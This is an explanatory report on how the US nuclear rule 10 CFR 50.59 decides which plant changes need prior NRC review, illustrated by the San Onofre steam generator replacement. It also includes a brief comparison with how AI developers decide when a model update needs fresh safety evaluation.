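# 10 CFR 50.59 and the San Onofre steam generators: deciding which changes need prior review

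## Plant licenses, steam generators and AI updates

10 CFR 50.59 is a US federal regulation under which the owner of a nuclear power plant decides whether a change to the plant needs prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The rule drew wide public attention through San Onofre, a nuclear station on the coast of southern California. Its owner, Southern California Edison, installed redesigned steam generators in Unit 2 in January 2010 and in Unit 3 in January 2011. Edison had concluded under the rule that the new generators did not need prior approval, although some related changes to the operating limits in the license did. Tubes inside the generators wore out far sooner than expected. One tube leaked on January 31, 2012, and in June 2013 Edison announced that it was closing both reactors permanently.

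By then, the generators in Unit 2 had run for about 1.7 effective full power years and those in Unit 3 for about one, according to the NRC's *SONGS Steam Generator Tube Degradation*. (An effective full power year is operation equivalent to one year at full output.) The leak released very little radioactivity. Three senior NRC officials, Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015), report in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* that many of the questions from the public and Congress were instead about how an owner could replace major components of a nuclear plant based on its own evaluation.

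### Steam generators and their tubes

San Onofre's two units were pressurized water reactors. In this type of plant, the core heats water in a closed circuit called the primary loop, and high pressure keeps that water from boiling (NRC, *Pressurized Water Reactors*). The hot water flows to a steam generator, where its heat boils separate water in a secondary loop. The steam spins a turbine and condenses, and pumps return the water to the steam generator.

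A steam generator is a tall steel vessel packed with tubes. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Steam Generator Tube Issues* gives sizes of up to 70 feet and 800 tons, with 3,000 to 16,000 tubes, each about three-quarters of an inch across. Heat passes through the tube walls from the primary water inside to the secondary water around them, which boils as it rises. At San Onofre each tube was an upside-down U, and the primary water flowed up one leg and down the other. The bends at the top sat in a fast-moving mixture of steam and water, where the tubes later vibrated and rubbed against one another. Above the bends, separators remove droplets from the mixture until 100 pounds of steam carry less than a quarter of a pound of water, according to the NRC's *Reactor Concepts Manual*. The same manual lists San Onofre 2 and 3 among the plants with two steam generators per reactor, so Edison had to buy four.

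The tube walls are roughly a millimeter thick so that heat passes through them easily, but they also have to hold back radioactive water at high pressure. The NRC's *Issue 163*, a file on a safety concern that an NRC staff member raised in 1991, distinguishes two functions of the tubes. They form part of the pressure boundary, the metal envelope that keeps cooling water around the core. They also serve as containment, because they keep the radioactive substances in the primary water from reaching the secondary water and the environment.

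Containment usually means the building around the reactor, which has concrete and steel walls several feet thick. But steam lines run from that building to the turbine, and plants sometimes vent steam from the secondary loop directly into the air. A hole in a steam generator tube can therefore let radioactive material bypass the building. Water that escapes this way is also lost to the plant, and operators may need it to cool the core in a serious accident.

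A steam generator tube leaks when primary water seeps through a flaw in its wall, and it ruptures when the wall gives way and the water pours through. Operators watch for leaks with radiation monitors on the steam lines and on the gases drawn off the condenser. They must shut the reactor down promptly if leakage passes a set limit of at most 150 gallons a day through any one steam generator. According to the NRC's *Steam Generator Tube Primary-to-Secondary Leakage* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, a tube often leaks before it ruptures, which gives the operators time to act. But it can also rupture with little or no warning.

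A small leak can give little warning of a tube rupture. At Palo Verde 2, a reactor in Arizona, operators had been measuring leakage of roughly 4 to 10 gallons a day in one steam generator, the NRC (1994) told plant owners. On March 14, 1993, with the reactor at 98 percent power, a tube ruptured and the flow rose to about 240 gallons a minute. That is more than 30,000 times the earlier rate, which was far below the limit at which a plant must now shut down.

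Leak monitoring is therefore not enough on its own, so owners also inspect the tubes during planned shutdowns. They plug the ends of a tube, or less often repair it, once damage extends past a set fraction of the wall thickness, typically 40 percent. The NRC expects tubes left in service to withstand, without bursting, three times the pressure difference of normal full-power operation and 1.4 times that of the accidents the plant was designed to handle.

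### What a license rests on

Before the NRC will let a pressurized water reactor run, the owner must analyze a tube rupture, among other accidents, and show that the radiation dose beyond the plant's fence would stay below the legal limits. This analysis and many others go into the final safety analysis report (FSAR), in which the owner describes the plant and argues that it is safe.

The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1998), a proposal to rewrite 10 CFR 50.59, explains what such a report contains. The report describes the plant and sets out its design bases, meaning the functions that each important piece of equipment must perform and the range of values, such as pressures, within which it must perform them. It also includes the safety analysis itself, in which engineers work out how the plant would respond to a list of possible failures. They usually assume the worst plausible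 values for temperature, flow and instrument error, and then suppose that the single most damaging equipment failure happens as well. The gap between what these pessimistic calculations predict and what the plant could withstand is part of its safety margin.

NRC staff review the safety analysis report, in some cases with their own calculations, and record why they found each analysis acceptable. Their acceptance often depends on a stated condition, such as the use of a computer code that the agency has approved. Because a license depends on particular analyses done in particular ways, a later change can weaken the basis for the license without exceeding any stated limit. The owner therefore has to keep the report up to date and compares every later change against it.

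Some limits are too important for the owner to change alone. The NRC writes these into the license as technical specifications, and the owner must get its approval before changing them, even slightly. They include the conditions under which the reactor may operate, the tests the owner must carry out and the settings at which safety systems act. The leakage limit and the 40 percent limit on tube damage are both technical specifications. Edison asked for amendments to the specifications on tube inspection and repair, and on the peak pressure in the containment building after an accident, but it installed the generators themselves without a license amendment.

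Everything else in the safety analysis report comes under 10 CFR 50.59. The eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online edition of the regulation, lets an owner change the plant described in the report without prior NRC approval if the change requires no change to the technical specifications and meets none of eight criteria, which concern matters such as more frequent accidents and new kinds of malfunction. The owner must keep a written evaluation giving its reasons and send the NRC a brief summary of such changes at least every 24 months. The agency may therefore learn of a change well after the owner has made it, unless an inspector looks sooner.

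The rule determines only who must review a change beforehand, and Dapas and colleagues stress that it does not establish that the change is safe. An owner has a separate duty, called design control, to have people other than the original designers check that a design is adequate. Industry guidance endorsed by the NRC puts this check before the 50.59 evaluation. Because the evaluation relies on the engineering being correct, a mistake missed in the design check can go undetected there too.

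### License amendments and the parties at San Onofre

When a change meets one of the criteria, the owner must apply for a license amendment. NRC staff review the application and explain in a safety evaluation why they approve or refuse it. This process is public, unlike a 50.59 evaluation. Under 10 CFR 50.91, the owner sends the application to the NRC and a copy to the state where the plant is located. The application includes the owner's analysis of whether the amendment involves a "significant hazards consideration", which roughly means a significant rise in the likelihood or consequences of an accident, a new kind of accident, or a significant loss of safety margin. If NRC staff propose to find that it does not, the agency publishes a notice and normally waits 30 days for comments. State officials may comment but cannot veto the amendment.

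Anyone whose interests the amendment affects may ask for a hearing. If the NRC finds that the amendment involves a significant hazard, it must offer the hearing before it decides. If it finds none, it can issue the amendment at once and hold any hearing afterward. The NRC's *Monthly Notice; Applications and Amendments to Facility Operating Licenses and Combined Licenses* traces this power to the Atomic Energy Act. In an emergency, when delay would shut a plant down or keep it from restarting, the NRC can also skip the advance notice if the amendment involves no significant hazard and the owner did not create the emergency by applying late.

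Contested hearings on licensing applications have often taken years. In October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule intended to shorten most of them to about a year and the simplest to about six months, partly by starting the hearing while the staff is still doing its technical review (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). Edison faced the older, slower process when it was planning its replacements. An amendment can delay an owner's project and let opponents of the plant challenge its engineering. The owner therefore has a commercial reason to prefer changes it may approve alone, and it also makes the initial decision about whether it may approve a change alone.

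Edison held the San Onofre license and answered to the NRC for everything done under it, including its suppliers' work. One supplier was Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, the Japanese engineering company that designed and built the replacement steam generators. After the generators failed, the NRC cited Edison for not verifying that Mitsubishi's design was adequate. The NRC is a federal agency with several parts that do not always agree, and each of them commented on San Onofre. The staff inspect plants and review applications, the licensing boards hear disputes, the commissioners can overturn the boards, and the inspector general investigates the agency itself.

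### Updates to AI models

Companies that develop AI models also change their products after assessing their safety, and they do so far more often than nuclear plants replace steam generators. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. People use the model through a larger system built around those weights. The system includes instructions that the model receives before a user types anything, which tell it how to behave. It also has safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and monitors that flag suspicious activity, and it may include tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs. An update can change the weights or any other part of the system. Further training alters the weights and can shift behavior that the developer did not intend to change. Adding a tool leaves the weights unchanged, but it may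 allow a model that could previously only describe how to break into a computer to try it.

Before releasing a major model, a developer usually evaluates its safety, sometimes with help from outside testers. The testers check, for example, whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, whether it deceives its users, and how easily people can get around its safeguards. The developer then publishes some of the results, often in a document called a system card. Such a document does part of the job of a safety analysis report by describing the system and giving evidence that releasing it is acceptable. That evidence comes from the version the testers examined, so after an update someone has to judge how much of it still holds.

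Repeating the whole evaluation for every reworded instruction would take up testers' time and delay repairs, including repairs to the safeguards. If developers never repeated it, the published evidence would eventually describe a system no longer in use. Similarly, the NRC said in 1998 that reading its rule too strictly would make owners and regulators spend effort on inconsequential changes, while setting the threshold too high could let safety margins erode without review, particularly when several changes add up.

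The comparison has limits. A plant owner measures a change against a document the regulator has examined, under a license the regulator can refuse to amend. An AI developer generally has no such license, and may have written both the safety assessment and the policy on when to repeat it. But in both fields, the company making the change knows the product best, has the most to lose from delay, and is usually the first to decide how much the change matters. Both fields therefore need to settle which changes the company may approve alone, which need a fresh review first, and who checks that the company has sorted them correctly.

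## How the rule on plant changes works, 1962 to 2000

### From "unreviewed safety question" to "minimal increase"

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted 10 CFR 50.59 in 1962 and revised some of its criteria in 1968. That version stayed in force for more than 30 years. It let an owner change the plant or procedures described in the safety analysis report without prior approval, unless the change altered the technical specifications or involved an "unreviewed safety question". The NRC reprinted the definition of this term when it rewrote the rule in 1999. A change involved an unreviewed safety question if any of the following was true:

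- It might increase the probability or the consequences of an accident, or of a malfunction of important equipment, that the safety analysis report already covered.
- It might make possible an accident or malfunction of a different type from any in the report.
- It reduced the margin of safety defined in the basis for any technical specification, meaning the written explanation of why that limit exists.

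The test covered any change that "may" increase a probability and set no minimum size, so read literally, it required approval for even a tiny increase. Owners also had little to measure an increase against. When plants were first licensed, engineers had sorted accidents into broad groups, such as those expected about once a year or about once in the life of a plant. They could seldom show whether a small modification had changed an accident's probability within its group.

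In 1989 the industry issued NSAC-125, a handbook for applying the rule. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997), the agency's staff thought the process was generally sound but could not endorse the handbook because parts of its advice, including on increases in the probability or consequences of accidents, did not match the wording of the rule. Many plant owners still based their procedures on it.

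This difference became clear after problems at Millstone, a nuclear station in Connecticut. Thompson (1997), in *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2*, recounts that in November 1995 the NRC's chairman asked the staff to examine whether better oversight would have revealed sooner that Millstone Unit 1 did not comply with its own safety analysis report. Reviews of 10 CFR 50.59 followed, and by 1996 it was evident that owners and the NRC interpreted the rule differently. The staff concluded that unclear terms had caused the problem.

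The industry complained that the rule required prior review of too many changes. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000) describes owners applying for license amendments for many changes with little or no effect on the plant, and some owners dropping beneficial changes once they learned these would need an amendment. The institute, as the industry's trade association, had an interest in a looser rule, but the NRC's commissioners accepted much of the argument. In March 1998 they told the staff to clarify the rule and to let owners make changes that involved only "minimal increases" in probability or consequences.

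The NRC published a proposal in October 1998 and received comments from 60 organizations and individuals, 40 of whom endorsed the institute's comments. A few commenters thought no new rule was necessary and the agency could endorse the industry's guidance. The NRC issued the final rule on October 4, 1999. It replaced the old test with eight criteria and defined terms, such as "change", that had caused disputes.

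It also dropped the phrase "unreviewed safety question". The phrase had led people to treat the evaluation as a judgment on whether a change was safe, when its purpose was to identify changes the NRC should review.

### Applicability

The new rule could not take effect until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had approved guidance on how to use it. The Nuclear Energy Institute submitted a final draft of its guide, NEI 96-07, Revision 1, in February 2000 and a revised version in November, after comments from the NRC staff. The NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000), or Regulatory Guide 1.187, endorsed the revised version as an acceptable way to comply. Owners could use other methods, and the NRC did not guarantee that every example in the industry guide would suit every plant. The rule took effect 90 days later, in early 2001, and most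 owners based their procedures on the guide.

Under the guide, engineers determine whether a change is safe and effective before anyone applies 10 CFR 50.59. The owner then checks whether the rule applies. The owner must seek a license amendment for any part of the change that requires new technical specifications. If a more specific regulation governs the subject, as with security and emergency plans, the owner follows that regulation instead.

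One project can fall under several processes. If an owner rearranges piping and also changes the settings at which a protection system acts, and those settings are in the technical specifications, the owner needs a license amendment for the settings but applies 10 CFR 50.59 to the rest of the work, including the piping. Edison divided the San Onofre project this way.

Maintenance is also outside the rule because it returns equipment to its original design. Replacing a worn part with an identical one is maintenance, but installing a part of a different design may not be. A temporary alteration made to support maintenance comes under the rule if the owner expects it to last more than 90 days while the reactor is producing power.

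### Screening

When the rule applies, the owner screens the change to see whether it needs a full evaluation. A "design function" is a task that the safety analysis relies on equipment to perform, or one that supports or affects such a task. The owner asks whether the change could worsen a design function, the way equipment or operators carry it out, or the analysis showing that it will work. If so, the change is adverse and goes on to a full evaluation. Changes with no effect, or only good effects, "screen out".

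The size of an adverse effect does not matter in screening. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2016) gives an example in a draft on digital equipment, which repeats much of the general screening text from the 2000 guide. An emergency diesel generator starts in 10 seconds, and the safety analysis assumes that it will start within 12. A new relay that delays the start to 12 seconds screens out, because the analysis still holds. A relay that delays it to 13 seconds needs an evaluation, even if the owner has rerun the analysis and shown that the plant would still meet every requirement.

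A change to a procedure can be adverse too. The 2000 guide describes a plant that moves its operators from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts, so that they walk their rounds every six hours instead of every four. The safety analysis report assumes that an operator would find a broken steam or water pipe within four hours. The new schedule undermines that assumption, so the owner has to evaluate the change.

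Changing one part of a plant may also affect another. For instance, extra heat on an ordinary heat exchanger could leave a shared cooling system less able to cool safety equipment. In 2001, the NRC warned its inspectors that an owner who only searched the safety analysis report for a component's name could miss such effects.

A change with both good and bad effects needs an evaluation, which should concentrate on the bad ones. The owner may consider modifications together if they depend on one another, as when a larger pump needs more cooling water. Otherwise the owner must consider them separately, so that an improvement in one place does not hide a loss of safety in another.

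### The eight criteria

In the evaluation, the owner checks the change against eight criteria and must obtain a license amendment if it meets any of them. A benefit under one criterion cannot offset harm under another. For example, a change that makes an accident more frequent still requires review even if it reduces the radiation dose from that accident.

| | The owner needs an amendment if the change would... | How the guide applies the criterion |
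|---|---|---|
| 1 | make an accident in the safety analysis report more than minimally more frequent | Where the owner calculates frequency, an increase of up to 10 percent is minimal. So is one that leaves the frequency below one in a million per year, or below a threshold specific to the plant |
| 2 | make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely | Where the owner calculates likelihood, more than a doubling is too much |
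| 3 | more than minimally increase the consequences of an accident in the report | "Consequences" means radiation dose, and the permitted increase depends on how close the dose already is to the legal limit |
| 4 | more than minimally increase the consequences of a malfunction in the report | The same dose test applies |
| 5 | create the possibility of an accident of a different type | Only accidents about as likely as those in the report count |
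| 6 | create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result | A new cause does not count if the report already covers its result |
| 7 | exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | There is no allowance for minimal changes |
| 8 | depart from a method of evaluation described in the report | The new results must be conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC must already have approved the new method for the intended application |

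Criteria 1 to 6 grew out of the old questions about probability, consequences and new types of accident. Besides adding the word "minimal", the NRC significantly changed the question about malfunctions. Owners now looked for malfunctions with a different *result* rather than a different *type*. Suppose a new pump could stop for a reason that would not have stopped the old one. If the safety analysis report already covers the loss of that pump, the new pump does not trigger criterion 6. The owner must still consider under criterion 2 whether the new pump is more likely to stop than the old one.

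The owner still has to look for different types of accidents. The guide's example is the rupture of several steam generator tubes at once. Engineers had studied this accident extensively, but some plants' safety analysis reports did not include it because it was so unlikely. If a modification made it about as likely as the accidents in the report, the modification could meet criterion 5.

Criteria 7 and 8 replaced the old question about margin of safety. The barriers in criterion 7 are the metal cladding around the fuel, the boundary that holds the reactor's cooling water (including the steam generator tubes), and the containment building. Each has numerical design limits. An owner that finds corrosion in its containment and wants to lower the building's design pressure from 55 to 48 pounds per square inch needs an amendment. It would also need one to raise the design pressure, because the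 criterion covers any change to the limit.

### How much is minimal

The figures in the table apply only where the owner has made a calculation, which the guide does not require. Owners normally use engineering judgment. Under the guide, an increase in accident frequency or in the likelihood of a malfunction can count as more than minimal only if it is discernible and attributable to the change. If the uncertainties are too large for an engineer to reasonably conclude that either has increased, the owner may treat the effect as negligible.

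Allowing "minimal" increases changed the rule more than the word suggests. Read literally, the 1968 rule required an owner to be confident that a probability would not increase at all. In its 2001 guidance, the NRC told inspectors that there should be some reason to conclude that a malfunction had become more likely, and that the owner did not have to prove it could not happen. This makes the rule workable for thousands of routine modifications, but an owner whose engineers fail to foresee a new way for a component to break will find no increase and so won't seek review.

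While the guide was being prepared, NRC staff thought the factor-of-two limit in criterion 2 was reasonable for a single component but wanted to know where to apply it, according to Pietrangelo (1999), the institute's director of licensing. If an owner altered a circuit breaker on a diesel generator, for example, the limit could apply to failures of the breaker, the diesel or the whole power system. Under the February 2000 text, an owner that changes a component applies the limit to that component. Doubling the failure rate of the entire emergency power system would probably make a total loss of power more than 10 percent more frequent, and would therefore meet criterion 1 instead. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2020) still quoted the same 10 percent and factor-of-two figures.

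For radiation doses, the guide gives a formula. An increase is minimal if it uses up no more than a tenth of the gap between the current calculated dose and the legal limit:

increase ≤ 0.10 × (legal limit − current dose)

The new dose must also stay within the NRC staff's guideline for that accident, which can be much stricter than the legal limit. If the dose already exceeds the guideline, the owner may add only 0.1 rem (a unit of radiation dose).

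The guide gives the example of a steam generator tube rupture. The calculated thyroid dose to a person at the edge of the site is 25 rem, and a modification would raise it to 29 rem. The legal limit is 300 rem, which is 275 rem above the original dose, and the increase may be up to a tenth of that difference, or 27.5 rem. The new dose must also stay within the staff guideline for this accident, which is 30 rem. The modification passes both tests.

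The allowance depends on the remaining gap, so it shrinks as a dose approaches the limit. In another example, control room operators would receive 4 rem after an accident, and the limit is 5 rem. The permitted increase is only 0.1 rem, so a change that raised their dose to 4.5 rem would need approval even though it would stay within the limit.

Small increases can still add up because the owner compares each change with the plant as it was just before, so the guide limits each change more firmly than the total. Eight successive increases of 10 percent would more than double the frequency of an accident. Ten changes that each used the full dose allowance would take up about 65 percent of the original gap, unless the staff guideline stopped them sooner.

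### Methods of evaluation and their inputs

Criteria 1 to 7 cover the plant and its operation, and criterion 8 covers the calculations that show the plant is safe. Both are necessary because an owner can make a plant look safer by changing only the calculations.

Suppose the calculated peak pressure inside containment after an accident is 45 pounds per square inch, and the design limit is 50. The owner revises part of its calculation method and gets 40. Neither the building nor the accident has changed, but the owner now appears to have twice as much margin, which it could use for later changes to the plant without asking the NRC. The revision therefore needs prior approval. If the revised method gave 48, the owner could adopt it without approval. The guide calls that result "conservative" because it leaves less room for later changes.

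An owner may also revise part of a method without approval if the results are "essentially the same", meaning they differ by no more than the margin of error for that type of analysis. For example, moving a program to a different computer would normally qualify if the new results were within 1 percent of the old ones.

A method of evaluation includes mathematical models, the treatment of uncertainty and the limits on a computer program's use. Input parameters are the facts about the plant that engineers enter into the method, such as flow rates, temperatures, dimensions and valve closing times. The owner treats a new input as a change to the plant and evaluates it under criteria 1 to 7.

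Some inputs count as part of the method. In one of the guide's examples, an analysis of a broken steam line assumes the reactor is running at 105 percent of normal power. The owner has abandoned a plan to raise the plant's power, so it reruns the analysis at 100 percent. Here, power is just an input. In a similar analysis of a large loss of cooling water, however, the NRC had noticed that some other assumptions were too optimistic and accepted the analysis only because the high power level made up for them. Lowering the power removes the reason for the NRC's acceptance, so the owner has to evaluate the reduction as a change of method.

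An owner may replace a method entirely without a license amendment if the NRC has approved the new one "for the intended application". This means the agency has approved it for the same type of analysis and the owner meets every condition of the approval. For example, a program approved for calculating stresses in components after a steam line break does not qualify for calculating the temperature in containment after the same break. The owner must also adopt the whole new method, without combining its more favorable parts with the old one.

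The NRC's approval of a method for one plant can cover another, but the second plant's owner has to check whether any difference between the plants bears on the NRC's reasons for approving the method. If one does, the approval does not carry over. Deciding whether two applications are alike enough takes judgment, and the phrase "intended application" later became part of the dispute over San Onofre.

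### A worked example: a slower valve

A hypothetical plant ventilates its containment building through a duct while workers move fuel. The duct has two valves, one behind the other, which close if monitors detect radiation. The plant's safety analysis report covers an accident in which a fuel assembly falls and breaks. It assumes that one valve sticks open and the other closes within 5 seconds, and it calculates a thyroid dose of 40 rem at the edge of the site.

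The existing valves close in 4 seconds, and the owner wants to replace them with sturdier ones that take 7. The technical specifications set no closing time, and the valves stay shut whenever the reactor is running.

The design function includes closing within 5 seconds, so the new valves are an adverse change and need an evaluation. Valves that closed in 4.8 seconds would be slower than the old ones but would still meet the assumption in the analysis, so the change would screen out.

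The evaluation begins with frequency, and criterion 1 is not met because slower valves do not make workers more likely to drop fuel. Tests suggest that each new valve would fail to close 1.5 times in 1,000 attempts, compared with once for the old model. This 50% increase is less than a doubling, and the duct still has two independent valves.

Suppose each second beyond the first five lets out enough gas to add 6 rem. At 7 seconds the dose rises by 12 rem, from 40 to 52. The legal limit is 300 rem, which is 260 above the original dose, and the rule permits an increase of a tenth of that difference, or 26 rem. The new dose is also below the staff guideline of 75 rem for dropped fuel, so the change passes both parts of the test. Because the analysis already assumes that one valve fails, the same figures show that the change meets criterion 4, which covers malfunctions.

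The new valves create no new type of accident. The analysis already assumes that a failed valve leaves its part of the duct open, so a failure would not have a different result. With the reactor shut down, the valves do not affect any of the barriers' design limits. The owner calculated the dose with its existing method and changed only one input, the closing time. It can therefore install the valves without a license amendment.

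| Closing time | Calculated dose | Increase | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 seconds | 40 rem | None | Screens out |
| 7 seconds | 52 rem | 12 rem | Needs an evaluation but no amendment |
| 10 seconds | 70 rem | 30 rem | Needs an amendment, because the increase exceeds 26 rem |

The owner of the 10-second valve has to judge the valve separately from any new model of how wind disperses the gas. If a new model gave a dose of 60 rem, the increase would appear to be only 20 rem, but the owner could not use that result to avoid an amendment. The valve still fails the dose test with the existing method. The new model is also a departure under criterion 8, because it gives a lower dose for the same release, unless the NRC has approved it for this use.

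### Records and reports

The written evaluation should explain the reasoning well enough that another knowledgeable person could follow it and reach the same conclusion. The NRC told its inspectors that a checklist with only a "yes" or "no" beside each criterion does not meet the requirement. The owner keeps records of changes to the plant until the plant's license ends, and records of changes to procedures for five years.

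The owner sends the NRC a report at least every 24 months. It covers only the changes the owner has evaluated and made, not those that screened out. The rule does not require records of those screenings, but owners usually have to keep them under their quality assurance programs.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) puts the volume at about 475 screenings and five evaluations per reactor each year, or about 49,000 in total nationwide. Roughly 99 percent of screened changes were therefore screened out, which means they were never evaluated against the eight criteria or listed in the owner's report to the NRC. Inspectors could examine only a sample of them, during an inspection held every three years, so the owner's first decision, whether a change was adverse, usually received the least outside scrutiny.

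### A threshold for review

The Nuclear Energy Institute describes 10 CFR 50.59 as a "threshold for regulatory review", not the final determination of safety. The owner is responsible for making sure every change is safe, and the NRC confirms the safety of those that cross the threshold.

A change can therefore need approval because it slightly increases one risk, even if it makes the plant much safer overall. An owner that finds it needs an amendment can apply for one, redesign the change or cancel it. The owner may build and test new equipment before the NRC decides, as long as that work does not itself need approval, but it cannot put the equipment into service. The owner bears the cost of this work if the NRC refuses the amendment.

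Equally, a change can need no approval and still be unsafe, if design control has missed an error in the engineering behind it.

Edison replaced San Onofre's steam generators under the 1999 rule. Amendments in 2001 and 2007 did not change its eight criteria. The new generators were not identical to the old ones, so Edison could not treat the replacement as maintenance. It had to screen the differences for adverse effects and evaluate any it found. It also had to compare the methods used for the new design with those in its safety analysis report, and decide whether any change of method needed the NRC's approval.

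## How San Onofre's new generators were designed and screened, 2001 to 2011

### The search for a supplier

In the fall of 2001, Southern California Edison formed a team to study replacing San Onofre's four steam generators. Units 2 and 3 had entered service in 1983 and 1984 with generators from Combustion Engineering, an American manufacturer. The units' licenses ran until 2022, but the generators had begun to degrade, and Edison expected them to wear out within several years. The team assessed six possible suppliers and wrote a specification for the new generators, according to the NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), a report by inspectors the agency sent after the tube leak.

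In February 2004 Southern California Edison asked the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the company's rates, to approve the project at an expected cost of about $680 million. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries submitted its bid the same month, according to a timeline Edison later published, and won the contract in September. By the time the commission approved the project in December 2005, Edison and Mitsubishi had agreed on the main features of the design.

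### Edison's early doubts

Mitsubishi had produced only three earlier designs with the same triangular arrangement of tubes, and none had bends as wide as San Onofre's.

In November 2004, two months after Edison awarded the contract, company vice president Dwight Nunn wrote to Akira Sawa of Mitsubishi, according to PBS SoCal's *SoCal Edison Responds to Boxer's Charges on San Onofre* (2013). Senator Barbara Boxer of California quoted the letter in a statement from the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee. Nunn called each unit "one of the largest steam generators ever built" and wrote that Mitsubishi would have to "evolve a new design beyond that which they currently have available". He feared that design flaws could wear out the tubes, a "disastrous outcome" for both companies. He also noted that the new generators were not "like-for-like" replacements, referring to earthquake calculations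 that Mitsubishi was still basing on the old units.

Nunn wrote again in June 2005. When this second letter became public in 2013, Friends of the Earth campaigner Damon Moglen argued that it proved Edison had known its design could cause vibration and cracking (*Pressed by Calif. Regulators, Edison Releases Letter*, 2013). Southern California Edison (2013) described both letters as evidence of responsible oversight, because Nunn had raised his concerns before anyone had completed or approved a design.

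The first letter shows that a senior manager saw the size and novelty of the units as a risk to the tubes and did not regard the project as a simple exchange of identical parts. It can't show that the company knew of a particular flaw, because Edison is right that there was no finished design in November 2004.

When Edison signed the contract, it accepted Mitsubishi's quality assurance program based on other utilities' reviews. Edison's staff then audited Mitsubishi's works in Kobe, Japan, in November 2004, followed up in March 2005, and concluded that the company's design control needed extra oversight. Further audits in October 2005 and February 2006 found enough problems that Edison kept the extra oversight in place until May 2006. The companies therefore made their most important design decisions while Edison still considered Mitsubishi's design control inadequate.

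### What changed and why

Edison stated in its specification that it intended to justify the new generators under 10 CFR 50.59. Mitsubishi wrote in its root cause analysis, which appears in the NRC's *Request for Withholding Root Cause Analysis and Supplemental Technical Evaluation Report Information* (2013), that this intention "imposed physical and other constraints" on the design. The new units also had to fit into the space the old ones occupied.

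Many of the changes followed from a new tube metal. The old tubes were Alloy 600, a nickel alloy prone to stress corrosion cracking, in which a metal under tension cracks in a corrosive environment. Edison chose Alloy 690, which resists such cracking better but conducts about 10 percent less heat. To deliver the same heat and keep a reserve of tubes that Edison could later plug, Mitsubishi increased the tubes' total surface area by 11 percent. It added 377 tubes to each generator. The tube walls were also thinner, 0.043 inch instead of 0.048.

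| Part | Original generators | Replacement steam generators | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube metal | Alloy 600 | Alloy 690 | Better resistance to cracking |
| Number of tubes | 9,350 | 9,727 | More surface, to offset the alloy's lower conductivity |
| Tube surface area | 105,000 square feet | 116,100 square feet | Same |
| Shape of the tubes | Some U-bends, some with two square bends | All U-bends | Allowed a new support system at the top |
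| Supports at the bends | Carbon steel strips fixed to the surrounding structure | Floating V-shaped bars of stainless steel | Less tube wear |
| Supports on the straight sections | Carbon steel lattices | Seven stainless steel plates with three-lobed holes | Less wear and corrosion |
| Central support | A "stay cylinder" under the tubesheet | None | Removed a region of fast flow |
| Weight | 620 tons | 643.6 tons | |

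The tubesheet is the thick steel plate that holds the lower ends of the tubes. In the original generators, a central column called the stay cylinder supported it from below. Steam and water flowed across the tubes faster in that central region, and the strips that supported the tube bends there, called batwings, had typically worn the tubes in generators of this type. Mitsubishi made the new tubesheet just over 28 inches thick so that it would not need the column. The company expected removing the column to eliminate the region of fast flow.

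Anti-vibration bars replaced the batwings. These flat bars run between the columns of tubes and hold the bends steady. Mitsubishi used six V-shaped bars between neighboring columns, so each tube had up to 12 points of support. The assembly rested on the tubes and was not attached to the surrounding structure. Small retainer bars at its edge kept it from shifting during manufacture or an accident.

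To make room for the extra tubes, some of these retainer bars had to be longer and thinner than any Mitsubishi had used before. Long, thin bars vibrate more easily, but the engineer responsible did not check whether the flow would shake them, because Mitsubishi had never checked for this in its earlier designs. The senior engineer who reviewed the work did not notice the omission.

Southern California Edison's *Root Cause Evaluation* (2012) describes the new bars and support plates as meant mainly to reduce wear and corrosion. NRC inspectors noted in 2012 that the same kinds of changes were common in other replacement generators. San Onofre stood out for how the changes combined in such a large unit.

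### High void fraction and the rejected fixes

The void fraction of a steam and water mixture is the share of its volume that is steam. Water damps a tube's vibration much better than steam does, so tubes vibrate more easily when the void fraction is high. At a design review meeting in May 2005, Mitsubishi presented calculations showing that the void fraction in the new generators would be high.

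The companies knew that the void fraction, the share of the volume taken up by steam, was high, but not quite how high. Mitsubishi's design program, FIT-III, predicted a higher void fraction than in the company's earlier generators. After the tube leak, engineers repeated the calculation with another program, ATHOS, and got a peak of 99.6 percent. That mixture was about 90 percent steam by weight, a lower figure because steam takes up far more room than the same weight of water. None of the earlier Mitsubishi designs in the comparison had reached this level.

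In mid-2005 the two companies formed a joint team to limit vibration and wear at the bends. It held video meetings every two weeks for the first six months and a technical or design review about every two months. Over five months Mitsubishi studied three ways of letting more water circulate among the tubes, which would have lowered the void fraction:

- a larger downcomer, the channel through which water flows back down to the bottom of the generator
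- larger openings in the plates that support the tubes
- one fewer support plate

In the final design, about 3.3 pounds of water entered the tube bundle for every pound that left it as steam. A higher ratio would have made the mixture at the top wetter. The team adopted none of the three changes, and in October 2005 it agreed that the design was the best available for San Onofre.

Mitsubishi later gave two explanations for this decision. In a supplemental technical report, it wrote that none of the alternatives lowered the maximum void fraction enough to justify such a significant change. In its root cause analysis, it wrote that measures with a larger effect had "unacceptable consequences". One difficulty it listed was that the changes might make the design harder to justify under 10 CFR 50.59. It also wrote that the team had judged its design to be the best within a set of constraints that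 included compliance with that rule.

The explanations are compatible if the smaller changes did too little and the larger ones had unacceptable drawbacks. On Mitsubishi's account, the wish to avoid a license amendment was one consideration against reducing the void fraction, but not the only one. The company did not identify which changes would have caused difficulty under the rule or which of the eight criteria they might have met. It also doubted that any feasible change would have reduced the void fraction enough to prevent the failure.

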